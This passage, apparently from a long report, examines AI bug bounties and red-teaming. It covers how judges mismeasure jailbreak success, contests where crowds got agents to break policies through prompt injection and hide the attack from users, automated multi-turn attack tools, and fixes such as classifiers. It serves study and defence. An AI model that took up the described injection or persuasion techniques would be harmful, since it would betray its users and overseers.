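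Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison. "Judge" here means whatever decides whether an attack succeeded, which may be a person but is usually another language model. If the judge recognises a share *T* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *F* of failed attacks, then a system with a true success rate *a* will on average get a measured rate of

*T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each system measures the rates as 46 and 60 per cent. Working backwards, this happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on the first system, but catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent on the second. The apparent difference in safety comes entirely from the judge making different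 kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

None of these problems apply to a finder who only wants to prove that a failure is possible, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. But a company that pays only for failures that occur above a certain rate, or pays more for a more effective jailbreak, relies on a measurement, so it faces all of them.

### How different judges scored the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The first was a keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was the judge mentioned above, a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions.

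For one method, the keyword check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96 per cent), the classifier counted 94, and the Qwen3 judge counted 4. The method ranked first of the eight under the keyword check and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request in English. A restated request contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm.

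For another method, however, the Qwen3 judge counted 56 successes where the classifier counted none, so it isn't always the strictest. A company therefore can't correct for its judge by assuming that it always overcounts or always undercounts successes.

The number of tries changed the ranking too. On one model, a method that made repeated revisions led a single-response method by 32 percentage points. When the researchers cut the revision method from five parallel searches to one and gave the other method five responses instead of one, the revision method trailed by 50 points. Because they changed both the number of responses and the way the search worked, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

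The study is small. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, check their judges against independent labels, or claim statistical significance. The difference between 96 and 2.7 per cent is too large for these limitations to explain, but the smaller differences could be noise.

### Different training runs, different jailbreaks

Even a carefully measured rate describes only the model that was tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if a developer trained the same model again. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage involves some randomness, such as the order of the training examples.

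Chang and colleagues took 25 different collections of pretraining text and trained three models on each. They then made two versions of every model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to every prompt, nearly ten million in all. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the failure rates on individual prompts matched, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

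Two models from the same pretraining run matched almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. So the weak spots depended much more on chance differences between pretraining runs than on the training text. Even when a run was repeated with the same text, order and starting values, tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations lowered the correlation to about 0.84.

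This affects claims about which attack is the most dangerous. Some of the prompts used one of 91 jailbreak templates, and the researchers checked whether the best template on one model was also the best on another. The same template was best on both models in 67 per cent of pairs that differed only in safety training order, but in 27 per cent of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same text.

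However, jailbreaks that work on one model often work on related models too. The 10 per cent of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93 per cent as often on a model from another training run on the same text. A prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten did the same to 61 per cent of models from another run on the same text, and to 59 per cent of models trained on different text. Someone who receives a report about one model therefore has good reason to test related ones, but can't assume that they share the flaw. Competing commercial models differ in more ways than these models did, so the figures may not apply to them.

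The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and all had the same basic design. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at two smaller sizes and, for one text collection, with different safety data. Nobody has repeated the test at the scale of a commercial model, partly because it requires several complete pretraining runs.

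### How often the judge was wrong

Chang and colleagues had millions of responses to score, so they used an automated judge, WildGuard, an open model that labels whether a response is a refusal. They counted every coherent response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Two of the researchers then labelled samples of responses by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels.

In a sample of 400 responses drawn from the 150 models, WildGuard marked about 55 per cent as successful attacks. Human labellers put the share at about 30 per cent. Only 53 per cent of WildGuard's "vulnerable" verdicts were right, though it caught almost 98 per cent of the real successes. Correcting for these errors lowered the average success rate across all 150 models from 53 to 28 per cent.

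An earlier audit covered 1,200 responses to a broader mix of prompts, including harmless ones. WildGuard judged 88 per cent of them correctly, while the researchers had predicted at least 90 per cent. Accuracy was lowest on the jailbreak prompts, where most of the errors were refusals that WildGuard had counted as successful jailbreaks. A judge can therefore be fairly accurate overall and still be unreliable on the cases that a bounty pays for.

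The human labels were also imperfect. In another set of 1,200 responses, the two annotators disagreed on 332. One was much more likely to label a response a refusal when the other saw harmless compliance, such as an answer that plays along with the request without giving anything dangerous. They settled the disagreements by discussion, and the final label matched the first annotator's about twice as often as the second's. Some of the apparent judge errors in the audits may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

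The main finding seems to hold despite these problems. When Chang and colleagues recalculated the correlations from human labels on four models, models from the same pretraining run still correlated more strongly with each other than models from different runs did (0.64 compared with 0.48). The sample was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A bounty program could use a judge with error rates like WildGuard's to sort reports. If the judge misses few real successes, staff can read only the reports it flags. Letting it approve payments would be a mistake, because nearly half of them might go to attacks that had failed.

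### Scoring severity

Once a company has confirmed a flaw, it still has to rank it against others. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for ordinary software, scores flaws from 0 to 10. *Prioritizing patching*, a guide from the security company Sophos, lists some of the questions behind the basic score, including what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. The scorer also rates as high, low or none the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of other systems connected to it.

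The US standards agency NIST warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". A severe flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses may pose little risk. CVSS users can adjust the basic score for current threats and their own circumstances, but many quote it unadjusted.

A chatbot that gives someone a workable plan for an attack has leaked no private data, changed no files and kept running normally, so a scorer could reasonably answer "none" to every question about impact. The basic questions also don't cover how often an attack succeeds, so a hijack that works once in a hundred attempts may get the same score as one that works every time.

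The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports that critics had faulted the previous version for neglecting health, human safety and industrial control systems. Version 4.0 added several supplemental measures, such as a safety rating and whether an attacker can automate the attack, but these do not change the score.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is developing a scheme called AIVSS for scoring flaws in AI agents. Ken Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion. The scheme starts with the technical flaw's CVSS score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten features that could make the damage worse. These include how far the agent can act without human approval,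 which outside tools it controls, and how much its behaviour varies on the same input. Spektion explains that the final score also takes account of current threats and any protections in place.

AIVSS is a sensible way to measure the extra danger of prompt injection in an agent with more access. But its ten features describe the agent, so two quite different flaws in the same agent receive the same ratings for them. Unpredictable behaviour also raises a flaw's severity under AIVSS but can disqualify the report under OpenAI's rule, so a finder could receive no payment for a flaw that scores highly. Both positions are defensible, since unpredictable behaviour is harder to guard against and harder to verify.

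Because AIVSS builds on CVSS, it suits agents that leak or alter something better than chatbots that give dangerous or biased answers. For dangerous answers, the StrongREJECT instructions offer a partial substitute. The judge first decides whether the model refused, in which case the score is zero. Otherwise it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1:

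(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8.

An answer with 4 for both gets 0.75, and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. The score doesn't measure harm, so a fluent insult and fluent instructions for a weapon would score the same. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the severity of harm separately from whether the model complied. The biology bounties avoid this problem because their dangerous questions are chosen in advance, so a better answer is also a more serious one.

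### A trial with 495 hackers

A public exercise at DEF CON in August 2024 tested many of these questions in practice. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

The organisers used Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, so a participant had to show that OLMo did not behave as its model card claimed. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each report was important and supported by evidence, and whether the behaviour contradicted the card. The organisers had made the card's claims too ambitious to be true so that participants would have plenty of flaws to find.

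Participants had to gather evidence that a failure was systematic, since a single bad answer was not enough. The software recorded every prompt and response, so nobody could run a hundred attempts and present only the failures. This guards against flukes more directly than a fixed threshold does. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

McGregor and colleagues compare the review of each report to a small scientific peer review. Because there were 200 reports, the panel started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most back after the quick checks, usually because they showed one example of a kind of failure that the developers already knew about.

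Many participants came from computer security, where one working example is normally enough, and they were frustrated at having to prove that a failure was systematic. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples, alongside the $500 reward for proof of a systematic failure. Participants quickly realised that they could produce many individual jailbreaks. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks but still paid it for other flaws.

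One security engineer began with individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel refused to accept them as sufficient evidence. The $50 reward for jailbreaks helped him, but he was frustrated again when the panel stopped paying it. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies concentrate on systematic flaws but keep some limited reward for single examples. The panel could also coach people in person, which would be much harder for a company handling thousands of online reports.

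Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card appeared to endorse every common use of a language model, including legal advice. The researcher then showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. A separate document had already excluded it, but the participants hadn't received that document. So the flaw was partly in the model and partly in what its developers had told people about it.

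Reports also exposed a problem outside the model. OLMo worked alongside a filter, WildGuard. The panel expected the filter to block harmful requests with a fixed refusal, but the organisers' setup passed them back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Participants couldn't see this. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, since users never deal with the model on its own.

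Some decisions remained difficult even with good evidence. The same answer could be harmless or dangerous depending on why the user wanted it, and some material that is illegal or taboo in one country is acceptable in another. The panel consulted legal experts on some reports, and for others had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Automated scoring tools confused participants more than they helped. McGregor and colleagues most wanted to add a simple way for finders to label each response by hand.

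They expect a product with a wider range of users to attract reports that need even more specialised knowledge. They advise a company that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This would spare reviewers some decisions they aren't equipped to make, but it would also turn away people with a good reason to ask.

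## Can the search for flaws be scaled up, and when is it finished?

The DEF CON panel had 200 reports to judge. A contest the following spring produced over 62,000 successful attacks in a month, and in November 2026 the maintainers of curl received 45 vulnerability claims in a single email. Developers can search on this scale by inviting a crowd, paying experts or having AI systems do the testing. These searches can find more flaws than staff can easily check, but they don't show how many are left.

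### What a crowd finds

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the spring contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the AI security company Gray Swan. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 AI models. The organisers set the models up as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, such as an assistant with access to medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which got an agent to break one of its policies. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

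The contest's prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. Google's invited specialists in Tokyo earned a little under $6,000 per report, but a report to Google was a much bigger thing than a single success in the contest. Some of the contest's prizes depended on how many times a participant broke the models, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep reusing it.

The organisers could handle this volume because each scenario specified in advance what the attacker had to achieve. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes reviewed it only when a participant appealed. DEF CON had no such fixed targets, so people had to read every report.

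Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest focused on prompt injection, with 464 participants, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid the attack from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

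A few skilled people accounted for much of what this crowd found. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Curl's bounty was similarly concentrated. By autumn 2024 it had made 69 payments to 27 people, and 25 of those payments went to Harry Sintonen. A larger crowd may therefore help mainly by making it more likely that someone this skilled joins.

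It is less clear that more people bring more varied ideas. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million. Jailbreak attempts, even those by people at hacker events, were hardly more complex than ordinary chat on measures such as range of vocabulary and predictability. This might mean a crowd mostly tries simple things. But the researchers identified jailbreak attempts by the toxicity of the user's language, which would miss a polite request for something dangerous. Simple attempts can also be quite different from each other.

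### Paid experts and automated testers

An expert can follow one lead for days, which few contest participants will do. There is little public evidence on how much expert work it takes to find each flaw in an AI model, so the nearest comparison comes from ordinary software. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with the help of OpenAI's models. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, wrote in *Daniel's week* for 12 June that the engineer had listed 22 issues, one of which the curl team had by then confirmed as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026). One engineer's week is too small a sample to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a list of issues can be much longer than the list of confirmed vulnerabilities.

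Automated testers use language models in place of human testers. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called STING, which tests whether AI agents will help with harmful tasks over a long conversation. One model writes a plan, another carries on the conversation, and two more judge the replies so that STING can adjust its approach. The researchers used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, which made 176 prompts. STING tried up to ten plans for each prompt, with up to ten messages per plan, so a full test of one agent took at most 17,600 messages. A commercial model wrote the plans, and the other parts of STING ran on four data-centre graphics chips.

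Talokar and colleagues scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16 when it received the request in a single message and 32 under STING. GPT-5.1's score rose from 24 to 34. STING's score is the best result from up to ten plans, so part of the increase may come from having more tries.

People still had to write the tasks and the checks that produce the score, and independent annotators reviewed a sample of the judges' verdicts in seven languages. When the judges flagged a refusal or a completed step, they were right at least 98 per cent of the time, and they caught 93 or 94 per cent of real cases. This is much better than WildGuard's record on jailbreaks, though the judges had a different task.

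### How discovery curves work

A discovery curve plots what a search has found against the effort spent on it. If the curve levels off, more searching of the same kind will probably find little that is new.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line as participants made more attempts. The line would look the same if participants kept reusing one attack with small changes, because the organisers removed only exact copies and counted an attack with one extra comma as new. The trend therefore doesn't show whether the supply of flaws is endless.

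Talokar and colleagues avoid this by counting each prompt only once. Their discovery function, Dis(*s*), is the share of prompts for which at least one of the first *s* plans worked. STING stops working on a prompt after the first success, so the curve measures how quickly it finds a plan that works, but not how many such plans exist.

To reduce the curve to one number, they add up its values over the whole budget of *S* plans:

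RMJD(*S*) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(*S*).

Restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD) adds up the share of prompts jailbroken so far after each plan in the budget. Suppose the budget is three plans, and model A has failed on 20 per cent of prompts after the first plan, 50 per cent after the second and 60 per cent after the third. Its score is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.3. Model B fails on 60 per cent of prompts at the first plan and on no others after that, so its score is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. Attacks eventually succeed on the same share of prompts for both models, but they succeed sooner on model B. The score also equals the average number of plans left in the budget at the first success, counting the successful plan and using zero for prompts where no plan works.

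The mean is "restricted" because counting stops at the budget, so a model that would fail on the eleventh plan gets the same score as one that would never fail.

STING's results level off somewhat as its budget grows. When the budget doubled from five plans to ten, GPT-5.1's harmful-task score rose only from 29.7 to 34.1, and the score of Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 67.8 to 72.7. This may reflect the limits of one tester rather than a lack of remaining flaws. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 with X-Teaming, an earlier automated tester designed for chatbots, which reached a score of only 5.0 with a budget of five plans. A developer who had used only X-Teaming would have thought the model much safer than it was.

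### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers use the same method for bugs, with two teams of testers in place of the two catches.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one team finds 40 flaws in a program and a second team, working separately, finds 50. Ten flaws are on both lists. The first team therefore found 10 of the second team's 50 flaws, or 20 per cent. If it also found 20 per cent of all the flaws, there must be 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 in total. In general,

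estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws in common.

Together, the teams found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain.

An estimate like this would help a developer decide whether to release a model. But the calculation only works if everyone agrees on what counts as one flaw, the teams search independently, and the set of flaws doesn't change during the search. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

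In ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if one change to the code fixes both, but there is no such test for jailbreaks. The table shows how the results in the invented example change when the developer counts the same reports in different ways.

| What counts as one flaw | First team | Second team | In common | Estimated total | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct failure, as above | 40 | 50 | 10 | 200 | 120 |
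| Each general method of attack | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Each exact wording | 40 | 50 | 0 | No finite estimate | Unknown |

The developer has either finished or barely started, depending on the definition. Dziemian and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. They counted 8,648 successful attacks by exact wording, and also sorted the submissions into 27 general strategies, using language models and then their own judgement. They wrote that they did not know the right way to remove duplicates when one participant used the same strategy many times.

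Teams that search in similar ways will also overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. If the two teams in the example used the same AI tool and had 30 flaws in common, the estimate would fall to about 67, with only seven left to find. The true total might still be 200, in which case the tool would have missed most of the flaws. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also lower the estimate. If the teams deliberately divide the work, they will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

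Finally, developers often replace their models. If the second team tests an updated model, some of the flaws the first team found may be gone and new ones may have appeared, as if the lake had been restocked between the two catches. Chang and colleagues found that separate training runs produce different weak spots, which suggests that the effect could be large.

The method might still work for a narrow question. A developer could freeze one model, choose a fixed list of scenarios and count each scenario that anyone can break as one flaw. In the 2026 contest, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Two independent crowds could give a fair estimate of how many of the other 24 were breakable, but not of how many dangerous scenarios were missing from the list.

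### Does finding flaws use them up?

Each flaw that a company finds and fixes leaves attackers with fewer to use if flaws are scarce, but attackers can just find another if the supply is practically endless. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about which is true of ordinary software.

Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, studied public records of vulnerabilities and could not show that people found them less often as a program aged. He concluded that publishing flaws might do little good, since it informs attackers without noticeably reducing how many remain. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, traced the vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system to the version of the code where each first appeared. About 62 per cent predated the seven-and-a-half-year study period. People reported these old flaws less often over time,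 but half of them lasted at least 2.6 years. I find the OpenBSD study more convincing on whether flaws run out, because it separates old code from new, so newly introduced flaws don't obscure the decline.

Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied 35 bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017). They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, so researchers tend to leave for new programmes where the easy bugs are still available. A company that stops receiving reports therefore can't assume its product is safe, because the researchers may have moved to other programmes.

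In May 2026, an outside team scanned curl with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five findings labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, noted that earlier AI tools had found the easier bugs and that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find.

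But curl still had many flaws left to find, and better tools had made its old code worth searching again. In June, the team published a vulnerability that had been in curl since March 2001 (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 26 June). In October, it fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). One of them, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with the company's new scanner, was among curl's worst flaws in a long time.

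AI models have no close equivalent to fixing one flaw in code and leaving the rest unchanged, because retraining can remove some weak spots and create others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks after their contest. About 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16 per cent worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this drop is probably progress, but the collection included attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, while nobody in the contest had searched for Gemini 3 Pro's own weaknesses.

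General weaknesses seem to last longer than individual attacks. Two of the three most successful strategies in the contest were kinds of persuasion that researchers had described well before it began. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Finding and blocking one attack at a time may therefore stop particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

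### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

In 2025, triaging each report sent to curl took three or four of the project's seven security volunteers and staff, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rewards offered? |
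|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Yes |
| March to May 2026 | About double the 2025 rate, reaching more than one a day | 15–16% (as of April) | Ended 31 January 2026 |

Suppose that three people each spend half an hour on every report and that one report in 20 is real. The team then spends about 30 hours per confirmed vulnerability. At an assumed $50 an hour, the checking costs $1,500, which is more than the average reward of $1,220 that curl had paid up to autumn 2024. This is a rough figure, because the team could dismiss obvious nonsense within minutes. Long, plausible reports took the most time to check, and language models write those easily.

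Curl tried several milder remedies first. LWN reports that Stenberg added a question asking finders whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open new accounts. Publicly shaming them helped a little. HackerOne's reputation scores didn't deter newcomers, who had no reputation to lose. Stenberg rejected suggestions to charge a fee for each report, partly because it would put off some finders with real flaws.

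The curl project then stopped paying for reports. Two weeks later, it was getting fewer of them, though a few junk ones still came in (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 12 February). In March, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, apparently without rewards, and the junk almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a new problem. Curl was getting twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and most of them were good.

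Stenberg gives most of the credit for this improvement to better tools rather than to the end of the rewards, as quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of several other projects described the same change. Still, the curl record shows that a well-known project can attract more good reports than ever without paying for them. Some finders may get their reward in publicity. The security company Aisle, for example, supplied six of the vulnerabilities that curl announced in June and wrote a blog post about its work.

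Other programmes also paused or cut back in 2026. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says most of the extra reports in Bugcrowd's March surge were wrong or low-quality, and that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) says Google stopped accepting "AI reports" in March, presumably meaning reports written by AI rather than about it.

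The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped taking submissions too. It had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on helping to fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne wanted to change this split because AI had made flaws easier to find.

In July 2026, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month so its members could rest. They caught up on other work, and no paying customer complained. But Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report minor flaws in public so more people can help check and fix them. This also lets attackers see the flaws earlier, which Stenberg accepts for minor flaws but not for serious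 ones.

Duplicate reports add to the work because finders who run similar AI tools on the same code write long reports of the same flaw, and the team has to read enough of each one to recognise it. However, the duplicates also indicate which flaws an attacker with the same tools would find.

### The case that discovery is becoming systematic

The flood of reports may also be a hopeful sign. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl within about ten months, perhaps a dozen of them for published vulnerabilities. Good reports now usually include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a finder's job. Anthropic's OSS Scanner is meant to rescan important open-source projects periodically. If searching becomes this easy, a project no longer has to wait for a stranger with the right skills to take an interest.

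SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the developers, in the weeks before its launch. After seeing only one confirmed flaw in curl, Stenberg called the excitement "primarily marketing". That was a reasonable view of one scan, but curl is a poor guide to what the model would find in ordinary software, because it had already been through years of testing and several AI scans. The serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner later helped to find also weakens his case, although Anthropic has apparently not said which model the scanner uses.

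The scanner's email of 5 November shows that automation can find flaws but still struggles to judge whether they matter. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something wrong, which is an impressive rate, but few of them were vulnerabilities. This was partly because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as one.

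Automated searching should help AI developers most where a program can check the result. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, software could compare an agent's actions with the forbidden one, so the organisers could process more than 67,000 submissions without a panel of judges. Developers can also rerun known attacks on every new version of a model and check the results the same way. For a biased answer or bad medical advice, somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure and write a test for it. Automation can therefore make the search systematic for failures people have already thought of, but its value for finding unfamiliar ones is much less certain.

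Even in curl's case, where most reports came with code to demonstrate the problem, maintainers had to do more than check them. The proposed patches were occasionally almost right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the email's 41 real problems, 11 still had no fix.

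## Can a reported flaw be fixed?

The curl team repairs a vulnerability by changing the faulty lines, checking that the finder's demonstration no longer works, and publishing a new version. Such a patch normally leaves the rest of the program unchanged. This works even for large batches of flaws. Chrome received 62 CVE entries in connection with a search by an unreleased Anthropic model, according to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, and Anthropic says that fixes are available.

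Patches can still be slow. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Five that the firm made public have fixes, but many that it reported privately do not. Even so, the people responsible for that software know what kind of repair it needs.

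A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, each of which affects many different answers, so a developer has to use less precise remedies.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | What it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Usually weeks or months | Can change unrelated behaviour and create new weak spots | Sometimes a whole class, but with no clear boundary |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Hours for an exact wording, days or weeks for a new filter | Refuses some harmless requests and uses more computing | One technique, or a class within the subjects it covers |
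| Limiting the product | Often the same day | Everyone loses a feature or some convenience | Every attack that needs the restricted feature |
| Suspending accounts | Minutes to days after detection | Some innocent users lose access | One user's attacks, while the flaw remains |
| Withdrawing the model | Immediate | Everyone loses the model | Every attack through the developer's own service |

Retraining seems closest to a patch, but it may do little against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Anthropic's Claude on prompts that people had written to get past a filtered version. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to 16 per cent of the prompts, and the normal version, trained to refuse, did so for 14 per cent. An input filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5 per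 cent. The first two figures are probably low because many of the prompts no longer asked exactly the forbidden question.

Product limits can fix a whole class of flaws without anyone having to list every attack. For example, if an agent needs its user's approval before it sends an email, planted text can't make it send one unnoticed, however the text is worded. But limits can cause problems when users don't know about them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits would also make a finder's work harder, because a deliberate restriction can look like a fault.

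Account enforcement works best against people who need many attempts, because their repeated blocked requests make them easier to detect. It does little against someone who copies a working jailbreak and succeeds on the first try. Banned users can also open new accounts, as they did on curl's bounty.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Developers rarely withdraw a model, but in June 2026 Anthropic took two offline. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

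During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get some help.

It is doubtful that the flaw justified any of this. Anthropic says that the technique had produced only routine defensive work, and that all eight other models it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who says she was the only outside expert to read the report, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that over a hundred security experts asked the government to lift the ban. Moussouris warned that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, because open-weight and Chinese models remained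 available.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for matching the response to a jailbreak to the danger it poses. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and expects to revise it.

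### Testing Anthropic's filters

The Fable 5 filter belongs to a line of work that Anthropic has tested unusually openly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that read a conversation and block prohibited material. Researchers write a "constitution", which lists permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes thousands of examples of both kinds, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers train the classifiers on them.

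In the original design, one classifier read the user's input and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model partway through. When someone finds a new kind of attack, the researchers can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. This may block related attacks as well as the reported one, but only on subjects the constitution covers.

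For the bounty that began in 2024, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

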